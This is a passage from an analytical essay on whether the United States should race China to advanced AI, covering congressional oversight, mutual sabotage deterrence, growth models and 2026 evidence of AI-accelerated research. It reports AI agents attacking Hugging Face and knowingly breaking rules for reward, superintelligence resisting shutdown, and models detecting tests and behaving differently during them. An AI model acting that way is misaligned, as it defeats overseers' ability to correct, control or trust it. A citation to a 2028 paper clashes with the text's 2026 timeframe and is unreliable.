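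These rules would mainly guard against weapons that malfunction. A commander loyal to a president who illegally stayed in office could still supervise his weapons properly. The draft requires weapons to comply with international law, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy, but that list omits the Constitution and the laws that limit the use of troops at home. Its protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other bills that Democratic senators proposed.

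None of this is law yet. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Even if the rules pass, the president may not follow them. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, a commentary critical of the administration, the administration denied that Congress had the authority to impose some of the limits in the previous year's defence act and refused outright to follow others.

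Congress can respond by cutting funding, investigating or impeaching. It needs information to investigate, and Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress makes requests about their government work and to work with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The directive would presumably cover AI companies with federal contracts.

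### Whether democracies start with enough protection

People who want democracies to lead can accept much of this and still say that the odds are better in a democracy. An American company can sue the defence secretary and sometimes win. Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*, so the president will face a hostile Congress from January. China has no independent courts and no opposition party that could win an election. If AI advances gradually, Americans will have several more chances to change course.

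History supports this reply. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that from 1920 to 2019, economic development protected democracies, and democratic backsliding was followed by survival more often than by breakdown. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the political scientist Daniel Treisman estimates that the risk of breakdown in the United States is far lower than it was in any democracy that has failed.

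But these studies cover a world in which every government needed its people. Rich democracies may have been safe because their wealth came from educated workers, whom no ruler could do without. If so, the studies are weak evidence about a country whose wealth comes from data centres. If wealth protects democracy for some other reason, perhaps because comfortable people have more to lose from political violence, AI could make democracies safer. The Gulf monarchies are rich and have stayed autocratic, which suggests that wealth alone does not make a country democratic.

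The reply is a good reason to prefer a democratic leader to an autocratic one, but it does not justify every measure that would help a democracy to lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a democracy has a 60 percent chance of leading and, if it leads, an 80 percent chance of remaining a democracy. The chance that it leads and remains a democracy is then 48 percent. If a secret national project raised the chance of leading to 70 percent but lowered the chance of remaining a democracy to 65 percent, the combined chance would fall to about 46 percent. A better-designed project might raise both chances. But Anthropic's 2028 paper, like most of the American debate, is almost entirely about the chance of leading.

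## The case that a bid for dominance would backfire

Some researchers argue that a race to AGI would leave even the likely winner worse off than if nobody had raced, judged only by its own security. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), makes the most careful version of this argument. The paper says a country races when it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, avoids rules that would slow its own companies, and tries to slow everyone else's. Amodei's call to slow down meets at most half of this definition, since he wants American companies to hold back too.

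### What racing assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

1. Someone could build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

Critics of a bid for dominance are willing to grant that AGI may come soon and that a rival's dominance would be a grave threat, but they doubt that building AGI first would bring dominance or that the rival is bound to race.

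Their doubt about dominance is easiest to see if AI progress is divided into numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Reaching AGI first would then achieve little unless the leader also got far ahead, and the follower could steal its models or sabotage its data centres in the meantime. An intelligence explosion might open a large enough gap, but very fast progress also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. The two philosophers claim only that this makes dominance less likely, not that it makes it impossible.

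The philosophers saw little sign in 2025 of a race with the rival. Governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models. Some of this has changed. More companies now keep their best models to themselves, and the Trump administration wants AI infrastructure of its own. The philosophers' other point has held up better. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race, so believing that a race is inevitable could cause one.

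Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. The supporters' best reply is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so faster progress helps them too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. A test showing that a model is dangerous is also of little use to a country that can't risk stopping. And even perfectly obedient AI would not prevent a war or stop a small group from misusing it. Preventing those requires laws and treaties, which take time to negotiate.

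The philosophers summarise this argument as a game between two countries. On the racers' view, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it alone holds back. With these scores, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. The philosophers lower the score for a two-sided race to 1 because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because dominance is doubtful.

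These two changes support the paper's conclusion less than the paper suggests. With the new scores, racing does just as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. The conclusion also requires raising the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can make AI safer. Each country then does best by holding back, provided it expects the other to do the same. The paper's case therefore depends heavily on whether cooperation is possible.

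### Losing, fighting or losing control

Rendall and colleagues describe three ways a race could go wrong for the United States. The simplest is that the country could lose, which looks unlikely while China is behind and short of chips. But an open American bid for dominance might make China try harder.

A race could also lead to war. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might go into a crisis believing it would win. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to decide, and a country that thought it was falling behind might let machines make some decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch.

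A government might also attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues are unsure how likely this is. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion in another country might alarm a government just as much. A race would also make the dispute over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, even more dangerous.

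The third danger is that people lose control of the AI. Developers train AI by rewarding what it does, but they often cannot tell why it does it, so the AI may behave differently in situations that training did not cover. An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off, so a superintelligence could resist its makers without hating anyone. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by OpenAI's agents is that year's best-known warning, and Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of it as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Attacking one company is still very far from controlling a country.

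If this happened with superintelligence, the lock-in argument would fail at step 3, whichever country was ahead. Congress or the Politburo might still meet, but their votes would decide very little if an AI with other goals ran the army and the economy and could stop anyone from shutting it down. The same AI could overpower the follower too. Any permanent outcome would depend on how the training had gone wrong rather than on the American constitution or Communist Party doctrine.

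Aschenbrenner would address this danger by spending part of an American lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes a great deal. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and Washington would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. Washington would also have to want to spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

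### Mutual sabotage

Even if one country raced for dominance, others might stop it before it finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang is the executive who paid for the "AI War" advertisement less than two months before the paper came out.

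If the United States came close to building superintelligence, China would have reason to stop the project. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of it, and at their mercy if they didn't. Beijing could start quietly, by spying and then getting insiders or hackers to spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

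Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States could not prevent such sabotage. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. If each country knows that the other would sabotage a bid for dominance, neither has much reason to make one. The lock-in argument would then fail at step 2.

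*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this balance is unlikely to last unless governments maintain it. It recommends that they agree in advance how to respond to threatening projects, open data centres to some inspection and build them away from cities. It also recommends leaving the data centres vulnerable, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each country must be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it, and that governments could deliberately strengthen both abilities.

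Critics doubt that a country would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves a little at a time. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a threshold, the point at which a large number of AI systems design their successors without human help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that a threshold need not be exact. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has yet taken down the American power grid, even though the generals have never said how destructive an attack would have to be.

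The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone notices a national power cut. A company can automate its research gradually and keep a few people nominally in charge, and a foreign spy might struggle to tell when it had crossed the line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis questions whether rivals can spot the critical stage and interrupt it. He thinks self-improving AI might go from that stage to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months to years, which would leave time for sabotage.

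Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was riskier than American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that agreed warnings would at least make a panicked attack less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether a race or mutual sabotage carries the greater risk of nuclear war, but they point out that if AI companies became very good at stopping hackers, missiles would be the only threat left.

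The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and two colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise the most damaging objection. They argue that a country threatened with sabotage may as well pursue its project, because it would also lose the project by giving it up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still force a racing country to spend heavily on protection, and that a country which fortified its data centres and refused to talk would reveal its intentions. Those burdens would slow a determined government but might not deter it. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something it valued more than the project, and such threats are the most dangerous and the hardest to believe.

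The historical cases that Hendrycks and his co-authors mention are not very reassuring on this point. The Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's. The philosopher Bertrand Russell earlier proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb. In all three cases the target was much weaker than the country that attacked it or might have done so, whereas at present MAIM would require China to threaten a stronger country.

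At best, sabotage would probably only delay dangerous AI projects. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let people train powerful AI without huge data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only to hold off such projects for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable.

Some Americans would not want such a stalemate even if it worked. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. It could instead promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules.

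### If the rival races anyway

People who favour racing answer most of this by saying that if one country holds back, the other will take the lead. Even some advocates of cooperation agree. Small Wars Journal's *The Code War* (2026), an essay by an American air force officer who wants the two countries to work together, says that a pause would leave either of them vulnerable to being overtaken. Hendrycks and his co-authors also think a voluntary halt would fail, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

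A country does not always give up much by showing restraint, though. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that leads in AI disappear within months, so a country that abolishes its safety rules to get ahead makes a lasting sacrifice for a temporary gain. He also thinks that good rules can speed up innovation, but much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation.

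The harder case is when restraint really would give up the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, saying only that nobody can be certain of this.

An example with invented numbers shows how a government's decision to race depends on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. The government gives its own victory a score of 100 and a loss of control a score of 0. In one version, it considers a rival's victory bad but tolerable and scores it 60; in the other, it considers a rival's victory nearly as bad as losing control and scores it 10. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win, provided nobody loses control. If only the rival races, it hurries less, and the chance of losing control is half as large. The table gives the government's average score when the rival races whatever the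 government does.

| Chance of losing control if both race | Race (rival's victory = 60) | Hold back (rival's victory = 60) | Race (rival's victory = 10) | Hold back (rival's victory = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 54 | 44 | 9 |
| 40% | 48 | 48 | 33 | 8 |
| 60% | 32 | 42 | 22 | 7 |

Suppose a government scores its own victory at 100, a rival's victory at r, and losing control of AI at 0. If both states race, the chance of losing control is p, and each is equally likely to win if control is kept. If the government holds back, the chance of losing control falls to p/2, and the rival wins if control is kept. Racing is then worth (1 − p)(50 + r/2) and holding back is worth (1 − p/2)r, which are equal when p = 1 − r/100. So a government that could tolerate a rival's victory, scoring it at 60, should stop racing once the risk passes 40 percent, while one that scores it at 10 should carry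 on until the risk reaches 90 percent. A government that thinks a rival's victory is worse than losing control should race whatever the risk. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials will reason this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about racing. The result also depends on assuming that a rival racing alone would be more careful. If it would be just as reckless, racing scores better in every row, because holding back gives up the chance of winning without making anyone safer.

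The choice changes if the rival might hold back too. Suppose the government scores mutual restraint at 80, and the rival will certainly race if the government does. At a 20 percent risk of losing control, a government that could tolerate a rival's victory should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 39 percent likely to do the same. For a government that scores a rival's victory at 10, the threshold is about 50 percent. So even people who dread a Chinese victory have good reason to find out whether China would hold back too.

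These scores count only one government's interests, although everyone else would share the risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton thought a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere was the most anyone should accept. Nobody knows the chance of losing control of superintelligence, but many researchers think it is far higher than that.

### Cooperation in 2026

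The best recent sign that the two countries might show restraint together is their September 2026 agreement to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The American side expects the dialogue to cover incident alerts and pre-release testing.

Alerts are the easier of these, because neither government wants the other to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues think countries could similarly share methods for making AI safer, and that this might succeed even if broader agreements failed.

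Shared testing would be useful but less reliable, since the most advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. Tests before release would also miss a model that a company or government never meant to release.

Alerts and tests would not limit how fast either country develops AI, so both governments could take part in the dialogue and keep racing. Washington's tighter chip rules and Beijing's hostile response to Amodei's slowdown plan that autumn suggest they might. The dialogue is good evidence that the two governments will talk about AI accidents, but weak evidence that either would give up a chance to get ahead.

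Stronger evidence would be an agreement to limit the training of the most powerful models, with some way of checking that both sides kept to it. Training still takes very large data centres, which inspectors could find fairly easily. But inspectors might also learn commercial and military secrets, which is one reason governments may refuse to let them in. Better algorithms will make inspection harder over time, so an agreement that relies on it would be easier to reach now than in ten years.

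## When a lead grows and when it shrinks

With most technologies, followers have caught up because copying is easier than inventing. AI could be different, because it might do both the work that makes an economy grow and the research that improves AI. If a small lead widened by itself in this way, it would greatly weaken one objection to racing, that reaching AGI first achieves little when the follower is close behind.

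### Growth that speeds up

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, asks whether the leading country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. The American economy is about eight times as big as the British one, and still would be after a century of equal growth.

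Davidson expects growth itself to accelerate once AI and robots can do essentially all work. A country can't turn extra income into extra workers today, but it could build more robots, which would produce more income, which would pay for more robots. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If he is right, though, an economy's growth rate rises with its size, so the bigger country grows faster. He illustrates this with an equation:

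Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If k = 0.01, two economies that start at sizes 2 and 1 initially grow by 2 percent and 1 percent a year. By year 40 they have reached 10 and about 1.7, so the larger is six times the size of the smaller. By year 49 they are at 100 and just under 2, and the larger is about 51 times the size of the smaller.

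The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it must stop being accurate before then. But the example shows how late the danger can become obvious. The ratio takes 40 years to rise from 2 to 6, then only nine more to reach 51.

The smaller economy also follows exactly the same path as the larger one, always 50 years behind. A country's lag can therefore stay constant, whether measured in years or, for AI, in months, while the gap in size becomes enormous. Estimates that China is six to eight months behind are little help in predicting how much of an advantage those months will give the leader.

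### Trade, copying and precedent

Davidson's equation treats each country as growing alone, but trading partners share in each other's growth. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half, much as industrialisation raised Britain's share, and that China could also pass half if it led in AI. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

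But no country makes everything it needs to grow. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds. The leader would keep its share of the world economy. If output was doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better terms.

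This works only if the losses are fairly even. Suppose a country with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of its production while everyone else lost one third. Its share would fall to about 43 percent, and the others could then outgrow it.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. They can learn from its products and announcements, and he thinks it unrealistic to stop a foreign country from getting a chip or robot and taking it apart. To prevent copying, the leading government would have to forbid many profitable exports, which would make its own country poorer in order to make others poorer still. Its companies would resist because each would lose sales to competitors.

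He also expects the leader to need foreigners. Suppose American companies have the best AI. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are elsewhere, so the companies could earn a great deal by letting their AI direct, say, German workers in German factories. Those factories would build the new robots, and the robots would build more robots in Germany. American companies might still collect most of the profits, or order their AI not to help anyone copy American products. But the machines would be in Germany, where the government could tax them or take them over.

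The last objection is that leaving others behind sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson lists several ways around this problem and finds two especially plausible: a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

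The second answer is better than the first. If the United States produces a quarter of world output and its allies together produce slightly more, the United States already accounts for almost half of the bloc's output. A lead in AI could raise that share above half, and the United States could then outgrow its allies too. The allies would have to trust that a future American government would still care about their shared ideology.

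Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls until they have outgrown the authoritarian countries. This is close to Amodei's entente, and it would give the United States and its allies permanent economic superiority.

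He also suggests that a small group might make the effort after seizing power in the United States, because it could use obedient AI to control the whole economy. Even an elected government would need far more control over private companies than it has now, which would put more strain on the country's political system (step 3).

### Whether automated research makes secrets easier to keep

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates the effect of copying, because people copy foreign products at human speed. If the leader's AI made progress 100 times as fast as people do now, the leader would make 50 years' worth of progress at today's rate in six months. If foreign engineers took those six months to copy a product, their copy would be obsolete before anyone could sell it.

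He adds that automated research would leave fewer people with secrets to pass on, because no human researcher would need to know the details of work that AI did inside a data centre. Stopping AI from leaking those details would be easier than stopping everyone in an industry from doing so, and an AI that far ahead could probably defend itself against hackers.

Davidson replies that followers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up along with inventing because a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo agrees this would be true of a follower with equally good AI, but he thinks one whose AI was six months behind during an intelligence explosion would still be much too slow.

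Kokotajlo is probably right about spying and staff who change jobs. His argument is weaker for technology that companies sell, because selling a product almost always reveals that the approach works, as OpenAI did with o1. The leader could keep its best AI to itself, but would then give up much of the foreign income that Davidson expects its companies to want.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how soon software would change the physical world. Davidson thinks rapid software progress might reach its limits before robots and factories had multiplied much. Followers could then get nearly equal AI and still have years to build their own robots and factories. Established companies might help them. ASML, for example, could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and sell to the follower. Kokotajlo expects software progress and physical growth to overlap, and thinks the leader could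 buy, hack or replace a company that refused its terms. He thinks even a small country with a six-month lead might outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Whether a lead of some months is enough depends on how fast factories can build more factories. Davidson considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI. The world's productive capital, such as machines and buildings, is worth about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and then doubled its holdings every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than everyone else. But he expects machines to take about a year to double at first, and at that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. If the physical economy starts that slowly, a lead of some months isn't enough, and Kokotajlo's case depends on much faster doubling or a longer lead.

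### Resources in space

Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of what technology can do, its growth would slow, and followers could reach the same limits by copying it. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If a country produced 90 percent of world output when collecting the rest became practical, and took 90 percent of that energy, other countries could match its technology and still remain far poorer.

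This would make an existing lead permanent without creating one. If each country took resources in proportion to its economy, their shares would stay the same. A country with 60 percent of world output could end up with nearly all the resources only if the first to arrive could claim them all, which the Forethought paper leaves open. Rivals would also have a strong reason to interfere before the leader finished, unless they believed its promises to respect their sovereignty.

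### The RAND model

Davidson treats copying as something the leader has to block. In Sytsma's RAND model, the leader can extend its lead even while knowledge keeps spreading, if its advantages reinforce each other quickly enough.

The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their technology is, how widely their economies use AI, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, so a gap of zero means they are equal, and doubling a gap squares the ratio, turning a 3-to-1 lead into a 9-to-1 lead.

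The technology gap changes at a rate called λx. If knowledge spreads, λx is negative and the gap shrinks. At −0.14, it would halve in about five years. If better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to outweigh that spread, λx is positive and the gap grows faster as it widens, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The gap in deployment has its own rate, λz, which he assumes is always negative because followers adopt AI too.

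The gaps also affect each other. Companies learn from using AI, so wider use improves the technology, with strength β. Better technology then encourages wider use, with strength ρ. Leaving out hardware and any temporary head start, the model comes down to this:

Yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

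When λx and λz are both negative, the gaps widen if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz, meaning that the gaps reinforce each other faster than they would shrink on their own. The table applies this test to three of Sytsma's examples.

| Example | β × ρ | λx × λz | Gaps without a hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Widen |
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | Shrink |
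| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Widen |

In the flywheel example, the gaps soon double every year, even though technology spreads fairly quickly and there is no intelligence explosion. In the scaling-wall example, the gaps eventually halve about every four years.

Hardware changes the third example. A country can't learn from AI that it has no chips to run, so the leader must first turn its higher income into more hardware. With Sytsma's numbers for the stable gap, the leader does this too slowly to pull away, and the gaps shrink, though they would take about 30 years to halve. With the flywheel, the gaps still grow under the same kind of limit, but they double only every four or five years. A shortage of chips therefore slows a leader down but doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the richer country can afford to build more.

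### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. Investment responded quickly to a gap in productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

About 20 to 24 percent of runs converged, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62 percent of runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that gap. The remaining runs diverged slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer, roughly the difference that already exists between many rich countries.

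A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year head start. But the share that converged hardly changed. In the model, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants would affect how far ahead the leader got but have little effect on whether the lead eventually faded.

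Ninety-six percent of the 100-fold gaps involved an intelligence explosion. Nearly all the others came from leaders that reinvested their income in hardware. The pure flywheel produced only two such gaps, because a shortage of hardware soon limited the growth in AI use.

Sytsma tested whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap if it acted once the leader was five times as rich. The most effective policy combined tight controls on advanced chips with measures to slow the building of data centres. At its strongest, it prevented 92.8 percent of the 100-fold gaps that didn't involve an intelligence explosion, but only 11.5 percent of those that did. In the second group, it delayed the gaps it failed to prevent by about 1.3 years on average.

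### Why the percentages depend on the assumptions

Sytsma wanted to explore many possibilities, and random draws from a wide range don't show which of them are likely. He warns against reading these results as a forecast that the leader has a roughly even chance of becoming 100 times as rich as the follower.

The range for λx matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, and every run with a positive λx diverges. Because 62.5 percent of the range is positive, choosing it determines in advance that about that share of runs will produce an intelligence explosion.

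The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500, only 82 did, or about 5 percent. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks an intelligence explosion has a 20 percent chance of happening should therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about 20 percent of runs, rather than the 51 percent found across all the published runs.

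The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on guesswork. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research would make software improve about four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress stays out of the follower's reach. If only a tenth stayed out of reach, the limit would be about 0.2.

His use of the result has another problem. He calculates how much the technology gap would grow in a year, but the model multiplies that number by the size of the gap. The two growth rates are the same when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is 20 times as good, the model makes the gap grow about three times as fast as his estimate supports.

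The ranges for β and ρ, from 0 to 1, also favour divergence. Sytsma says they have no empirical precedent. At the midpoint of 0.5, a leader with 2.7 times as much effective labour per person, counting both people and AI, would improve its technology by about 65 percent relative to the follower in one year through learning from use alone. Much smaller values seem at least as plausible. He also holds all these strengths constant for 20 years, although ideas may become harder to find and a very large gap gives the follower more to copy.

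The finding that late intervention fails also depends partly on the assumptions. The strongest policy lowers λx by only 0.06, so it can end an intelligence explosion only if λx was already below 0.06, which covers about an eighth of the positive range. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would do better. The more hopeful figure of 92.8 percent assumes that the follower restricts the leader's chips, which Washington could do to a leading China far more easily than Beijing could do to a leading United States.

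A lead in AI could last without an intelligence explosion, but it rarely became overwhelming in the model's simulations. The expectation that one country will dominate within 20 years therefore depends mostly on AI speeding up its own development.

### Evidence from 2026

The best evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training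 compute had not caused the acceleration. It found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year.

A second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning about automated research.

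The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. He adds that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better versions of itself, less than a year away. But about a year of faster progress at one company is weak evidence for that forecast.

Outsiders also can't check much of the work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that the report came out shortly before Anthropic offered its shares to the public, when a story about rapid progress could help the share price. But METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI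 development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, which a company would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to look fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* similarly reports that the share of research tasks its AI agents completed on their own rose between March and October 2026, from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79 percent of the time, but at launching them only 35 percent. OpenAI says people remain central to its research, and CNA reports that METR likewise found that AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

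These figures show that AI helps people improve AI, but they don't yet show a process that keeps getting faster without more people or chips. Some people, including Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubt that such a process is coming.

In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) argues that the measured doubling of overall progress understates how much AI has sped up research work. AI doesn't directly supply more chips or data, and each new idea is harder to find than the last, so AI must have sped up research work by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Linch treats this as a reason for alarm, and it does show how much AI already contributes. But it also means that a very large increase in research work produced only a doubling of progress. If further increases yield even less, the acceleration could level off while AI keeps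 getting better at research.

### From faster research to a wider lead

λx describes the gap between two countries, so faster research at Anthropic doesn't mean that λx is positive. Chinese laboratories can also use AI to speed up their research. The gap causes further widening only if the leader gains more from its better AI than the follower gains from copying and from its own AI.

So far, the public tests don't show the lag growing. British government tests found a narrower gap in cyber skills in July 2026 than in 2025, while Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed. This is decent evidence against a runaway lead up to that summer, but weaker evidence about what has happened inside the companies, because the tests compared released models and METR's estimate includes unreleased ones.

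The gap between the leader and a follower could grow even if the lag in months stayed constant. In Davidson's example, progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, so six months contain as much progress as about eleven months did before.

Some early signs suggest that Kokotajlo is right about secrecy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company withheld the details from METR's report partly because publishing what drives the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). For now, though, Anthropic's human researchers know those details and could still take them to another company if they change jobs.

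Automated research may also make chips more important. The typical researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September, and the heaviest users used about $23,000 worth. Researchers typically said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep their best coding agents for three months. Chinese laboratories have far fewer chips, and they can't use a chip for training or for customers while it runs a research agent. If agents take over more of the research, the American advantage in computing power could start to widen the lead even if Chinese companies keep copying everything they can see.

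## Whether a lead can become dominance over rivals

A country far ahead in AI would still have to turn its lead into power over countries that did not want to obey it. Britain, as the first industrial economy, and the United States, as the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, both gained a great deal of influence, but neither gained control of its main rivals.

### The American nuclear monopoly

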